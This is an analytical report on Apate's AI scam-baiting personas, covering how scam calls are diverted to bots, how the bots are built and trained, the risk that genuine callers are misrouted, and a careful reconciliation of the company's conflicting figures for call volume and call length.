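# Apate's AI scam-baiting characters and the figure of 600,000 scam calls a month

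## What is Apate, and what was reported in August 2026?

Apate, also written Apate.ai, is an Australian company whose AI characters pose as scam victims. They answer calls and messages from fraudsters, prolong the conversation, and try to gather information that banks and phone companies can act on. On 19 August 2026 the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph reported that Apate had almost 200,000 of these characters, that scammers had made 600,000 calls to them, and that the company's customers included banks and telecom companies on several continents.

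The web address of Cointelegraph's article gives the figure as 600,000 calls a month, but the article's text gives it as 600,000 calls in six weeks for one Australian telephone company. That is about 430,000 calls a month if the calls were spread evenly, so the figure in the address is about 40% too high unless it also covers other customers. The six-week figure is more specific and safer to quote, though it also has to be consistent with Apate's other figures.

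The figure of 200,000 characters is also hard to interpret without a definition of what counts as one character. Each character is a persona, an invented person with an age, an accent, a manner and a life story. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, generates the persona's replies. Many personas can run on one model, so adding one may take little more than writing another description. In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank) announced a fleet of "thousands of AI-powered bot profiles" (CommBank, 2025). The increase to 200,000 doesn't show how much more work the system does, and calls and minutes are better measures of that.

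### How a phone scam works

Phone scammers start by calling large numbers of people. Internet calling lets them do this cheaply from anywhere and make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen, according to *Scamming the scammers* (Molloy, 2023), an early Macquarie University article on the technology. The first contact is often a recording that asks the listener to press a key. Anyone who does is connected to a person with a script, who may pretend to work for the listener's bank, the tax office or a software company that has supposedly found a virus.

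That person has to win the victim's trust, make the matter seem urgent, and then walk the victim through steps such as reading out a security code, opening a fake website or letting the caller control the computer. The victim pays last, and may do so by transferring money to a mule account (a bank account, often in another person's name, that scammers use to receive or move stolen money), sending cryptocurrency to a wallet, or buying gift cards and reading out the codes.

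The early steps of a phone scam cost almost nothing, but the later ones need human labour. VICE's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet’s Favorite Telemarketing Troll* gives rough prices from telemarketing research: about four US cents a minute for an automated call, up to a dollar a minute for a human caller, and about 20 cents a minute for one in a call centre in India or the Philippines. At 20 cents a minute, a 40-minute call costs the scammer's boss eight dollars, which isn't much compared with the proceeds of one successful theft.

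But the caller could have spent those 40 minutes on somebody else. Dali Kaafar, the computer scientist who founded Apate, told Molloy that scammers make thousands of calls a week and succeed in only a small percentage of them, so they have to call a great many people to find a few victims. A patient, friendly listener who will never pay is therefore worse for them than someone who hangs up immediately.

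Scam-baiting means posing as a likely victim so that a scammer wastes time or gives away information. People did this as a hobby long before AI was involved. The website 419eater, which opened in 2003, gathered people who answered advance-fee emails, in which the victim is asked to pay a charge up front to release a fortune that does not exist. By 2013 its forum had more than 55,000 registered accounts. According to Сизов (2026), in *Апате відправляє агентів ШІ під прикриттям*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article about Apate, baiters have talked scammers into reading entire books aloud and even getting ridiculous tattoos. The baiter usually loses as much time as the scammer does, but a machine that can hold a conversation removes that limit.

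### Lenny, Re:scam and Daisy

The best-known early machine, Lenny, is a set of 16 recordings in the voice of a slow, lonely old man with an Australian accent. An anonymous IT worker made it in 2009 to deal with telemarketers who rang the office, and released it publicly in 2011. The software plays the first four recordings in order, to get the caller's pitch going, and then loops through the other twelve until the caller gives up. It has no speech recognition and cannot hold a conversation. It waits for a second and a half of silence and then plays the next clip, in which Lenny might say that he is proud of the family or has to go and quieten some ducks.

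Lenny worked much better than one would expect. In *Using chatbots against voice spam*, Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) transcribed 200 of the 487 calls then public and found that the caller clearly recognised a bot in only 5% of them. VICE reported that seven callers decided Lenny had dementia and asked for the nurse. Lenny works partly because his phrases are vague enough to fit nearly any sales pitch. Sahin also pointed out that Lenny takes charge of the conversation, so the caller has to adjust to the old man's rambling.

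The recordings make Lenny look more effective than it usually was, though. Calls in the study lasted 9 minutes and 43 seconds on average, but somebody had chosen to put those calls online. Mango, the pseudonymous programmer who runs the public Lenny server, told VICE that it received about 300 calls a day and that only 1 to 2% of them went past ten minutes. Many calls were silent or were recorded messages waiting for a key press. The difference between striking long calls and ordinary short ones also matters when judging every later system, including Apate's.

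Lenny could not draw information out of scammers. It could not answer a question about its bank or ask where to send the money. If a scammer did mention an account number, someone had to listen to the recording afterwards to find it.

Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, applied the idea to email in 2017 with Re:scam. People forwarded scam emails to the program, which replied to the scammers as an invented person and asked one question after another. Its template replies could keep a correspondence going because scammers who work by email expect delays and odd answers, but the templates limited how well the replies could fit a scammer's story. Re:scam could not take phone calls, and it depended on people noticing scams and forwarding them.

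By the time the British mobile network O2 presented Daisy, the "AI Granny", in November 2024, the technology had changed. Daisy turned the caller's speech into text, had a language model write a reply in character, and read it out in an elderly woman's voice, so it could respond to what the caller had just said. O2 reported calls of up to 40 minutes and built a public-awareness campaign around Daisy. Daisy answered numbers that O2 had planted on the lists scammers call from, but did not intercept scam calls to ordinary customers. Marketplace's *How AI chatbots are turning the tables on scammers* (2025), a radio interview with Kaafar, mentions Daisy as a similar project from another company, but Apate had already been testing bots on live calls for a year and a half when O2 presented Daisy.

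### From a family outing to a company

Apate's origin story begins in 2021, when a scammer rang Kaafar, a professor who heads the Cyber Security Hub at Macquarie University in Sydney, during a meal with the family. Kaafar played along to amuse the children and kept the caller talking for 40 minutes at lunch, according to Molloy's 2023 account, or 44 minutes at a picnic, according to Lacsina's *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* (October 2026). Kaafar had lost as much time as the scammer, which led to the idea of having a machine do the job.

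The research group first used machine learning on recordings of scam calls to identify the usual scripts and the ways callers exploit people's fears. It then trained chatbots on real scam conversations from calls, emails and social media chats, and gave them cloned human voices. To attract scammers, the team spread honeypot phone numbers, which exist only for scammers to contact, on web pages and in spam apps.

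By June 2023 the bots were keeping live scammers on the line for five minutes on average, and the researchers were aiming for 40 minutes. Five minutes is about half of Lenny's average in the public recordings, but those calls were hand-picked and many of the callers were telemarketers. Australia's Office of National Intelligence paid for part of the work through a research grant programme. At this stage Apate was a university system, which the researchers had named after the Greek goddess of deception.

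The company is a spin-out, a business set up to sell what a university's researchers have developed. Some sources date the spin-out to 2023, while Lacsina and Сизов both give 2024. Startup Daily's *AI-powered cyber-intelligence startup Apate.AI nabs $2.5 million Seed round* (2025) also gives 2024, and names Peter Eckermann and Brad Joffe as Kaafar's cofounders. The company existed by 20 August 2024, when Macquarie University (2024) called it a spin-out and announced a pilot with CommBank, Australia's largest bank, with federal funding.

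Macquarie University's project record, *Pitting AI Against Phone Scams*, lists the project as running from 25 July 2024 to 15 July 2025. It also contains the clearest statement of the original theory. If a large proportion of scam calls went to bots, scammers would spend much of their time making no money, and the business would stop being profitable. A small number of bots would annoy some scammers without changing the economics, which is why Kaafar had been saying since 2023 that the scheme needed telephone companies. They already block huge numbers of suspected scam calls, and Kaafar wanted them to send those calls to bots.

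The Australian Department of Education's *Groundbreaking research tackling real-world problem* (2025) describes a publicly funded seed grant for the project, from a programme that had put more than A$26 million into 100 research projects, an average of about A$260,000 each. Eckermann credited the grant with turning an idea into something the company could sell, and said the bots now worked in more than 12 languages. In January 2025, Kaafar told Marketplace that Apate had recently expanded beyond phone calls with a version for WhatsApp.

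In August 2025, Apate raised $2.5 million (presumably Australian dollars) from private investors in a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. OIF Ventures led the round and Investible joined it. In August 2026, Apate raised another US$8.15 million, which it also called seed funding. The second sum is more than three times the first even if both are in US dollars. Cointelegraph's article appeared that same month, when Apate had good reason to promote its largest numbers.

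### Who the customers are

Two customers are beyond serious doubt, and CommBank is the better documented. In June 2025 the bank itself said that the pilot had grown and that it was using Apate's information to produce alerts and blocks in near real time. CommBank (2026), the bank's February 2026 account of how it is adopting AI, still lists Apate as a partner. A bank has no phone network on which to intercept calls, but it receives scam intelligence, which consists of details from scam conversations such as accounts, wallets, links, phone numbers and the names of the organisations that scammers pretend to represent.

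The other confirmed customer is TPG Telecom, an Australian operator. GSMA's *Apate.ai*, a case study from the trade association of the world's mobile networks, describes a pilot in which TPG diverted more than 280,000 scam calls to Apate's bots. In a diverted call, the telephone company suspects a scam and connects the caller to a bot instead of the customer they dialled. Lacsina reports that by October 2026, Apate put TPG's total at nearly 590,000. If TPG is the telephone company that Cointelegraph left unnamed, that total is hard to reconcile with 600,000 calls in six weeks.

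TechCrunch, as relayed by Сизов, describes the clients as banks, telephone companies, government bodies and utilities, but only CommBank and TPG have been publicly named. The Australian Department of Education wrote in June 2025 that people were using the technology against scams in the United Kingdom and South-East Asia, but it named no customers in either place. Its page is a success story about a grant, based on interviews with the founders, so it probably repeats the company's own description. The university's project record lists a government security office among the pilot's partners, but a partner in a research project is not necessarily a customer.

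Apate says it has customers on several continents, but the evidence that outsiders can check comes from one bank and one telephone company, both Australian. The wider customer list may still be accurate, because banks and telephone companies often prefer to keep quiet about their defences. CommBank itself declined to discuss its methods.

That may change through Mobileum, a company that sells analytics software to telephone operators. MSSP Alert's *Apate.ai partners with Mobileum to combat scams globally* describes a partnership, announced in September 2026, under which Mobileum will offer Apate's bots to operators around the world. Mobileum is a sales channel, not a customer, so the deal does not yet add to the number of networks that divert calls. The deal does fit Apate's business model, which is to sell software and live alerts to institutions. 张 points out in *假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”！*, a Chinese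 report on the business, that there is no app for people who want to send a nuisance caller to a bot. Ordinary phone users may never know that their call went to one.

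## How does a scam call reach a bot, and how does the bot keep it going?

Before a bot can answer a call meant for an ordinary phone customer, the telephone company has to decide that the call is probably a scam. It must decide before anyone has spoken, so it relies mostly on the caller's number and calling pattern. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023), a study from Kaafar's group at Macquarie, describes two common filters: lists of known bad numbers, and reputation scores based on how a caller has behaved. *Apate.ai use case* (2025), GSMA's write-up of the TPG pilot, describes the diverted calls only as "high-risk", so it's unclear how TPG chose them.

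Phone companies still block most of the scam calls they catch. Vodafone, TPG's mobile brand, blocked 37 million scam calls between January and mid-December 2025 and, starting in April, diverted about 435,000 to Apate's bots, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Australian (Niesche, 2025). That is roughly 85 blocked calls for every diverted one, although the count of blocked calls starts three months earlier.

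### From the phone line to a spoken reply

When a phone company diverts a call, the scammer hears someone pick up. According to CyberSecTools, an online directory of security products, Apate connects to phone networks through two standard internet telephony protocols, SIP, which sets up and ends calls, and RTP, which carries the sound. Apate's software can run in the cloud or on the phone company's premises. The directory lists a set-up time of less than a day for a phone company, which is presumably the vendor's own estimate.

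When an AI agent takes a phone call, the provider normally opens a two-way audio stream between the call and the agent's software, according to *Telephony and Real-Time Transport for Voice Agents*, a guide from the speech-software maker Picovoice. The sound is poor because a phone line carries only 8,000 samples a second, less than a fifth of a CD's rate. This makes a scammer's account number harder to transcribe, but it probably also hides small flaws in a synthetic voice.

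Like O2's Daisy, the agent then converts the caller's speech to text, writes a reply and speaks it in a synthetic voice. The language model also receives the conversation so far and a description of the persona to help it stay in character.

Only some of this is documented for Apate. The company uses Amazon Bedrock, through which companies rent access to language models, and Amazon SageMaker, which hosts Apate's speech models, according to a session description on AWS Summit 2026 KB, a third-party site about an Amazon cloud-computing conference. The order of the steps is an inference from Daisy and other phone agents. Apate may instead use one of the newer models that take in speech and produce speech with no text in between.

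The software also has to extract and store whatever the scammer reveals. In the TPG pilot, according to GSMA, this included impersonated brands, scripts, bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and the hours when scammers were busiest. TPG used some of it to improve the rules that flag suspicious calls.

Speed is the hardest part of the design. Kaafar told Marketplace that the bots have to reply within about 300 milliseconds, because people expect replies that fast in a real conversation. Lenny's pauses were five times as long, which suited his character, a slow old man, but would sound odd from a 30-year-old persona.

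To reply in 300 milliseconds, the software has to start each step before the previous one finishes. It probably transcribes while the scammer is still talking, predicts when the sentence will end, and starts speaking before the model has written the whole reply. Saying "um" or "hang on" straight away would also give the model a second or so to write the rest, and make the persona sound more human. Designers of voice agents often use such fillers, but it is only a guess that Apate does.

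The bot also has to handle interruptions. Wood and colleagues found that scammers talk over their victims to stop them asking questions or disrupting the script. A bot that kept talking when interrupted would reveal that it was a bot, so it has to listen while it speaks. The two-way streaming in the conference description would make that possible.

### Honeypots and chat accounts

Apate can receive scam calls through its own honeypot numbers, without waiting for a phone company to flag them. The numbers belong to nobody, so Apate can assume that nearly everyone who rings them is a scammer, a telemarketer or someone who has misdialled. Kaafar told CommBank that by June 2025 the handful of numbers from the university trials had grown into a large set connected directly to phone companies' networks.

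Honeypots attract scammers who collect numbers from the web or dial at random. They are less likely to attract a scammer who has bought a list of one bank's customers and addresses them by name. Diverted calls can include that kind of scammer, because the calls were made to real customers' numbers. However, diversion can also intercept genuine calls.

Scam calls can also reach a bot by a third route, through call centres. According to CyberSecTools, an employee who receives a scam call can forward it to a bot. Mistakes should be rarer than with an automatic filter, because the employee has already heard the caller speak.

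Text bots can go looking for scammers. 紫牛新闻's *澳洲公司派AI“卧底”主动被骗* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes agents that patrol forums and chat groups and approach suspected scammers, posing as potential victims. They also answer emails and text messages and click on phishing links, which lead to fake websites that steal passwords or card details. An unnamed Australian bank has also used agents that place calls, and according to the report, these agents disrupted 22 scam operations.

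The text bots work on WhatsApp, Telegram and SMS, and CIO&Leader's *Outsmarting the scammers* adds TikTok. Apate's customers can give a text bot a specific mission, such as getting the scammer's bank account number or wallet address. Timing is much easier in text because people don't expect a WhatsApp reply within 300 milliseconds. A bot that replied instantly at every hour would look suspicious. Some bots answer at once, while others put the conversation off or promise to call back later, according to SecurityLab's *Цифровой лохотрон наоборот* (2026), a Russian account of a WIRED article.

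### What 350,000 personas means

CommBank quoted Kaafar as saying that the bots vary in gender, age, tone and "cultural nuance", and that Apate had tuned them with Australian slang and humour. A persona is probably a written description that the language model receives at the start of a conversation, plus a setting that selects the voice. The model then has to stay consistent with what it has already said, so a persona who claims to live alone can't call out to a spouse later in the call.

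SecurityLab and 紫牛新闻 both gave the number as about 350,000 in October 2026, two months after Cointelegraph put it at almost 200,000. TechCrunch, in Сизов's translation, still wrote of "thousands" of agents that month. These counts could all be correct if the reporters were counting different things.

The larger figures make most sense as a count of combinations, since a small amount of writing can be combined into a huge number of personas. For example, descriptions for two genders, eight age bands, 12 languages, ten temperaments and 100 life stories would give 192,000 personas. Another 80 life stories would bring the total to about 346,000. Apate reports the 12 languages, but the other numbers in this example are invented.

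The company's other figures also show that 350,000 bots can't all be busy. Co-founder Brad Joffe said the system engaged tens of thousands of scammers a day, according to 紫牛新闻. Even at 90,000 a day, about three-quarters of the personas would be idle. Lacsina reports that Apate has had 2.5 million conversations in total, which is only about seven per persona over the company's history.

The number of simultaneous conversations is much smaller still. Apate says its bots have taken a total of 17 years from scammers. If they had done so entirely in the last 12 months, they would have averaged 17 conversations at any moment. The real average is lower because the bots have been running for more than a year. Busy hours must be far above the average, and the system may well have room for many more calls. GetApp's *Apate Reviews, Prices & Ratings* (2026), a software-directory listing that reads like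 the company's own sales material, advertises capacity for millions of simultaneous interactions, though this is different from the number that take place.

Having many personas still makes the bots harder to recognise. Lenny was a single character, so anyone who had heard the recordings could recognise him. A scammer who meets a different persona each time has no single voice or story to warn colleagues about. But scammers hear the voice long before they learn the life story, so the number of distinct voices probably matters more than the number of personas. If 350,000 personas shared 50 voices, a call centre that spoke to many of them might start to recognise the voices.

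### Learning from human baiters

Victims rarely record the calls in which they lose money, so researchers have little data for training a fake victim. Kaafar's group turned to YouTube, where human scam-baiters publish their conversations. Wood and colleagues collected 825 videos and discarded about 60% because they contained no real scam conversation or only short snippets. They also removed videos in which the baiter was sarcastic or abusive, and cut each recording at the point where the baiter revealed the joke. This left 341 transcripts and 90 hours of conversation.

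The first motivation given in the study was to build AI bots that pose as victims. Baiters suit that purpose well because they deliberately drag calls out. Based on the study's totals, the average conversation lasts about 16 minutes and has roughly 45 turns on each side. A bot would need to give about 45 believable replies to match an average baiter.

Scammers in the transcripts follow scripts. In a social security scam, the caller claims to be an official, describes a criminal investigation linked to the victim's social security number, promises to help prove the victim's innocence, and then asks for a fee to speed things up. Wood and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats a conversation as a series of unseen stages and infers the current stage from the words. For the common scam types, it identified the stage or one next to it about 80% of the time.

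A second program identified the type of scam. It was right 80 to 90% of the time after one utterance, and 92 to 98% of the time after five or six. A bot could use this to predict a request for payment and have its persona start searching for a purse. But the study tested the programs on transcripts, not inside a working bot, and it isn't clear that Apate's product uses them. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that a current one could probably keep track of the scammer's script without a separate program.

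The general method of training is better documented. Thomson Reuters' *Conversational AI trained to bust scammers’ business models using scam script patterns*, an article about the early prototype, describes a system that learned from more than 100 scam calls. Kaafar called it the opposite of Siri and Alexa, which try to finish an interaction quickly. According to GetApp, Apate now fine-tunes its bots by taking an existing model and training it further on scam-baiting calls. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the software tries out replies, receives a score based on how long the scammer stays, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour.

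Call length is a sensible measure of time wasted but a crude measure of information gathered. A call would score well even if the scammer had put the phone down and walked away. Asking for the scammer's account number might cut a call short and still be worthwhile. Kaafar told Marketplace that bots may aim either to waste time or to reach a particular objective, and that they compete with one another to get new information. So call length can't be the only goal, but it isn't clear how Apate weighs it against the others.

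The choice of recordings creates another problem. Social security and refund scams make up 73% of the transcripts, and most of the material concerns American scams, while an Australian bank's customers hear different stories. YouTube baiters are also performers, who publish the calls that went well. A model that copied them too closely might be more entertaining than any real victim, and a scammer who has met a few baiters could recognize the style. Apate now has its own recordings from a very large number of live calls, and these should be a better guide to what works.

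### A call about a MacBook

Niesche describes a scammer talking to one of Apate's bots for seven and a half minutes. The scammer claimed to be from Amazon's fraud department and said the customer's account had been charged $999.98 for a MacBook Pro. The exact amount fits Wood and colleagues' finding that scammers avoid round numbers. The bot responded as a concerned customer who believed the story but didn't quite understand it, which encouraged the scammer to go on and gave them something to explain.

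The scammer then went through the details of the purchase. The bot can delay here by letting the scammer explain them. A persona who isn't sure what a MacBook is, or who wonders whether a grandchild ordered it, can ask about almost every detail. These examples are invented, because Niesche mostly recounts the scammer's side of the call, but they fit the confused character the bot was playing.

Next, the scammer asked for credit card details, supposedly to cancel the order. This request is hard for a bot to handle, because a refusal would probably end the call and a made-up card number would fail as soon as the scammer tried it. Niesche doesn't report how the bot replied, but 紫牛新闻 lists a bad signal, missing reading glasses and pressing the wrong key among the excuses that Apate's personas use.

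Two of these would fit the MacBook call. The persona could agree to read out the card number but be unable to find the glasses, which delays giving the number without refusing. A bad line could then force the scammer to repeat the request. Pressing the wrong key is more useful when the scammer wants the victim to work through a menu or install something on a computer. In each case the persona seems willing to obey but is held up by a small practical problem, which gives the scammer a reason to be patient.

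The bot also has to avoid seeming too easy to fool. SecurityLab describes personas that are wary but leave the scammer enough hope to keep pushing. Kaafar told Molloy that in the 2023 trials, scammers asked for information the team had not trained the bots to give, and the bots still came up with believable answers. *Disrupting scammers with an army of AI bots*, a page from Australia's Economic Accelerator, the government programme that funded the project, has a video of a bot on a scam call, speaking as a man with an Australian accent.

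The longest call in the TPG pilot lasted 54 minutes, according to GSMA. Kaafar told Marketplace in January 2025 that some Apate calls had gone on for more than an hour, and by October 2026 SecurityLab was reporting calls of over two hours. These figures needn't conflict, because the 54 minutes, though often quoted as Apate's record, covers only one customer. It is also the longest of more than 280,000 calls diverted in the pilot, so it is a poor guide to the length of ordinary calls.

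Kaafar also said conversations of 20 to 27 minutes happened "very, very often", but didn't give a percentage. If they made up a large share of the calls, that would be a more impressive result than the record.

### Genuine callers who reach a bot

Any filter that screens calls before anyone speaks will sometimes be wrong. Legitimate telemarketers and clinics that ring hundreds of patients in a morning have calling patterns a bit like a scammer's. If a scammer fakes someone else's number and enough people report it, the filter may also start to flag calls from the number's real owner, who could then ring a friend and reach a bot instead.

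GSMA reports that the TPG pilot had a "false positive escape", which restored genuine calls wrongly flagged as scams in under 20 seconds. The case study also reports 98% "scam traffic detection accuracy", but GSMA doesn't define accuracy, so the figure doesn't establish that very few genuine callers would reach a bot.

If accuracy means the share of all calls that the filter classifies correctly, a high figure doesn't show how many scams the filter catches or how many genuine callers it sends to a bot. If only 1% of calls were scams, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would catch no scams. If 50,000 of a million calls were scams, a filter with 98% accuracy would make 20,000 mistakes. The number of genuine calls diverted to a bot could then be anywhere from zero, if every mistake were a missed scam, to 20,000, if every mistake were a genuine call flagged as a scam.

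Now suppose the filter is right about 98% of scam calls and 98% of genuine ones. This definition is stricter, but the result still depends on how common scams are among the calls the filter checks. The numbers for a million calls are as follows.

| Share of calls that are scams | Scam calls diverted | Genuine calls diverted | Genuine share of diverted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,800 | 19,800 | 67% |
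| 10% | 98,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 50% | 490,000 | 10,000 | 2% |

In the first row, two out of three people who reach a bot are innocent, although the filter is as good as in the last row. There are so many genuine calls that 2% of them outnumber all the scams. Kaafar estimated in 2023 that Australians each received six or seven scam calls a month, according to Thomson Reuters. That would match the middle row for someone who gets about 65 calls a month in total.

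Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, gives a similar example for call centres that want to spot AI callers. Of a million calls, 2% come from bots, and the detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the humans. It therefore flags 29,400 people and 19,000 bots. Cutting that 3% to 0.1% would make 95% of the flags correct. The company concludes that until a detector is that precise, a call centre should route flagged callers elsewhere rather than refuse them. Diverting a call to a bot that can hand it back follows the same logic.

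A third possible meaning is that 98% of the diverted calls were scams. This may be the most likely, because it is the easiest to measure. TPG can check what callers said to the bots, but it can't listen to all the calls it put through to customers. If this is what GSMA means, about 5,600 of the 280,000 calls diverted to bots were genuine. At the same rate, TPG's later total of nearly 590,000 would include almost 12,000 genuine calls.

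How much this matters depends on the 20-second escape, and GSMA doesn't explain how it works. CIO&Leader reports Kaafar as saying that Apate can distinguish genuine callers from scammers, presumably by what they say. Twenty seconds is a short time for that. A scammer's average turn lasts about 11 seconds in the transcripts of Wood and colleagues, so the bot might hear only one or two full turns before it has to decide. Their program did fairly well after one utterance, but it only had to tell one kind of scam from another, not recognise a genuine caller such as a clinic.

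The check that returns genuine callers to the customer can also make two kinds of mistake: it can leave a genuine caller with a bot, or put a scammer through. Suppose that 590,000 calls reach the bots, that 2% of them are genuine, and that the check is right 95% of the time. About 590 genuine callers would stay with a bot, and almost 29,000 scammers would get through to customers. Apate could stop most of those scammers by returning a call only when the software is very sure it is genuine, but then more genuine callers would stay with the bots. GSMA gives no error rate for either kind of mistake.

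Even a perfect check wouldn't help everyone, because some people will assume they have the wrong number and hang up within 20 seconds, and the phone company can't restore a call that has ended. Someone calling in an emergency might lose time they can't spare.

The effect on genuine callers depends, though, on what would have happened to their calls without the bots. Niesche says Vodafone diverts some calls instead of blocking them, as Kaafar had originally proposed. If TPG chooses its calls the same way, a genuine caller diverted by mistake is better off than one whose call is blocked, since the bot at least offers a way through. The risk for genuine callers grows if a phone company considers diversion harmless and starts diverting doubtful calls that it would previously have let through.

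## How many calls do the bots take, and how much time do they use up?

TPG has probably diverted about 590,000 calls to Apate's bots since April 2025, and the average call lasted about a minute. Apate reports 2.5 million conversations across all its customers. Cointelegraph's figure of 600,000 calls a month is probably TPG's running total, rounded and mistaken for a monthly one.

Most of the published numbers come from Apate, but both named customers have also given counts. Amelia Limbrick, who manages customer security and fraud at TPG's Vodafone brand, told Niesche that 435,000 calls had been diverted by December 2025. Commonwealth Bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* (2026) reports more than 350,000 voice and message interactions since the bank launched its own team of bots in 2025. Eyers (2026) describes a visit to that team in *How CBA is using AI bots to trap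 and disrupt global scammers*. An earlier count from the same visit, 272,000 conversations, appears in *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers*, an article on a phone-number lookup site.

Three reports of the figures from October 2026 almost certainly repeat one statement by Apate, so they don't confirm one another. Lacsina used numbers that Apate had shared with TechCrunch, and 杨 (2026), in *AI初创公司Apate用智能体伪装受害者接触电诈分子以收集情报*, also credits TechCrunch. EconoTimes' *Apate Completes $8.15 Million Seed Round for Scam-Engagement AI* (2026) gives the same numbers without a source.

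The table lists the main published volumes. One comes from the announcement of the Mobileum partnership, which the telecoms publication Pipeline carried in September 2026.

| Published | Volume | Scammers' time | Period | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Almost 10,000 calls a day | 600 hours a month | Current rate | Calls at one telephone company; hours for all bots | Kaafar, in Australian Department of Education |
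| June 2025 | "Hundreds of thousands" of calls | Not given | Since late 2024 | CommBank pilot | CommBank |
| August 2025 | Over 280,000 calls | Over 100 days | Since April 2025 | TPG | GSMA |
| December 2025 | Over 435,000 calls | Seven months | Since April 2025 | TPG's Vodafone brand | Niesche |
| April 2026 | Over 272,000 conversations | Not given | Since August 2025 | CommBank | *CBA AI Decoys Log 272,000 Conversations With Scammers* |
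| August 2026 | 600,000 calls | 500 days | Six weeks | One unnamed Australian telephone company | Cointelegraph |
| Undated | "Hundreds of thousands" of calls a day | Not given | Current rate | Unclear | Kaafar |
| September 2026 | Over 350,000 voice and message interactions | Not given | Since 2025 | CommBank | Commonwealth Bank |
| September 2026 | "Tens of thousands" of interactions a day | Not given | Current rate | Unclear | Pipeline |
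| October 2026 | Nearly 590,000 calls | Not given | Not given | TPG | Apate, in Lacsina |
| October 2026 | 2.5 million conversations | 17 years | To date | All customers | Apate, in Lacsina |

Adding these rows together could count some calls twice. CommBank has no phone network, so its "hundreds of thousands" of calls in June 2025 may include calls that TPG diverted and also counted. The bank's bots now use mobile numbers that TPG supplies, so both companies could also count conversations on those numbers.

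### A month, six weeks or a running total?

If 600,000 were TPG's monthly rate, TPG would have had more calls in a single month than Apate reported in October for the whole TPG programme. The rate is more believable for all of Apate's customers together. It comes to 20,000 conversations a day, which fits the "tens of thousands" in the Mobileum announcement. But at that pace the bots would reach 2.5 million conversations in just over four months, so they could only have started taking that many calls recently. Another problem is that Cointelegraph gave the number for a single telephone company.

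The six-week figure has the same problem if the unnamed company is TPG, because a programme that has diverted fewer than 600,000 calls in total can't have diverted 600,000 in six weeks. TPG had diverted more than 435,000 calls by December 2025, so another 600,000 in the summer of 2026 would have taken its total above a million.

The six-week figure could be correct if it came from a second telephone company, but nobody has named one, and it would be quite a coincidence if its six-week count nearly matched TPG's count for a year and a half. Apate's total of 2.5 million is large enough to include such a company, because TPG's 590,000 calls, CommBank's 350,000 interactions and another 600,000 calls add up to only 1.54 million.

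The 600,000 figure fits much better as a running total for TPG. The count was 280,000 in August 2025 and 435,000 in December, so a later count near 600,000 is believable. The October figure is slightly lower than the August one, which shouldn't happen with a running total, but rounding could explain it. TPG's count grew by about 15,500 a month between December and October. At that rate it would have reached about 560,000 by the time Cointelegraph's article appeared, and a company trying to impress a reporter could easily round that up to 600,000.

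If this reading is right, diversion at TPG has slowed down, which is awkward for Apate. TPG diverted about 70,000 calls a month in the first four months, about 34,000 a month from then until mid-December, and 15,500 a month after that. TPG may have become choosier about which calls it diverts, or scammers may be ringing its customers less. The 590,000 figure may also have been several months old when Apate gave it to TechCrunch, in which case the slowdown after December would be smaller or might not exist.

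It isn't clear where the six weeks came from. A dated count from TPG would settle this. The most recent one with a clear start and end is Limbrick's from December 2025.

### The daily figures

Kaafar's "almost 10,000 scam calls a day" from June 2025 doesn't match the TPG trial either. *AI Chatbots Fight Scammers*, an article on the same lookup site, says the 280,000 calls came in over four months, or about 2,300 a day. The higher number may be the bots' capacity, since Startup Daily reported in mid-2025 that they could answer "up to" 10,000 calls and 2,500 texts a day. Asian Banking & Finance's *CBA deploys AI bot army to study scam attacks* later gave the same two numbers as counts of bots instead of daily limits, with 10,000 voice bots and 2,500 message bots.

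The figure of 600 hours a month that Kaafar gave at the same time is well supported. Four months at that rate is 2,400 hours, exactly the 100 days that GSMA reports for TPG. If the bots had taken 10,000 calls a day, 600 hours a month would allow an average of only about seven seconds per call.

The claim of "hundreds of thousands of calls a day" is much further off. At 200,000 a day, Apate would reach its lifetime total of 2.5 million in less than two weeks. That rate would also require more calls than TPG's filters catch. Mavenir, which supplies TPG with call-blocking software, reported that TPG blocked almost 19 million calls in the first half of 2024, or about 103,000 a day. Limbrick's figure of 37 million for most of 2025 gives nearly the same rate, and Kaafar told Thomson Reuters some years ago that one telephone company was blocking 100,000 to 120,000 a day.

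Australian telephone companies blocked 109.9 million scam calls in the last quarter of 2025, according to ACMA (2026), the country's communications regulator. That is about 1.2 million a day, so 200,000 a day would be a sixth of all blocked calls. Kaafar may have meant the calls that telephone companies block, or a total rather than a daily figure. CommBank's "hundreds of thousands" in June 2025 was a total for the whole pilot, and is believable as one.

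Even "tens of thousands" of calls a day can only be true of recent months. If all 2.5 million conversations had taken place since April 2025, the average would be about 4,500 a day. Judging by the growth in their own totals, TPG and CommBank together account for roughly 1,100 a day in 2026. If the bots now handle 20,000 or more a day, nearly all of those calls come from customers Apate hasn't named or from its own honeypots.

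### The average call

Dividing the time by the number of calls gives an average for each set of figures.

| Figures | Calls or conversations | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPG, to August 2025 | 280,000 | 100 days | 31 seconds |
| TPG, to December 2025 | 435,000 | Seven months | 42 seconds |
| Cointelegraph, August 2026 | 600,000 | 500 days | 72 seconds |
| All of Apate, October 2026 | 2.5 million | 17 years | 3 minutes 35 seconds |

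All four are shorter than the five-minute average of the university's bots in 2023. But those bots answered honeypot numbers, while a telephone company's filter may forward many calls that would never have become conversations.

TPG's average call length is rising. If the 600,000 is a running total, the calls that TPG added between August and December 2025 lasted about a minute each, and those it added after that lasted about two and a half minutes. This is encouraging for Apate, and better bots could be the reason. TPG could also have stopped diverting calls that end within seconds, which would explain both the longer average and the falling number of calls.

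*AI Chatbots Fight Scammers* gives a different average for the TPG trial, 2.6 minutes, and a total of 155,000 minutes. The two figures can't both apply to all 280,000 calls, because 155,000 minutes over that many calls is 33 seconds each. The 2.6 minutes probably covers only the calls in which the scammer talked to the bot. If the other calls lasted ten seconds each, about 45,000 calls, or 16% of the total, would have been real conversations.

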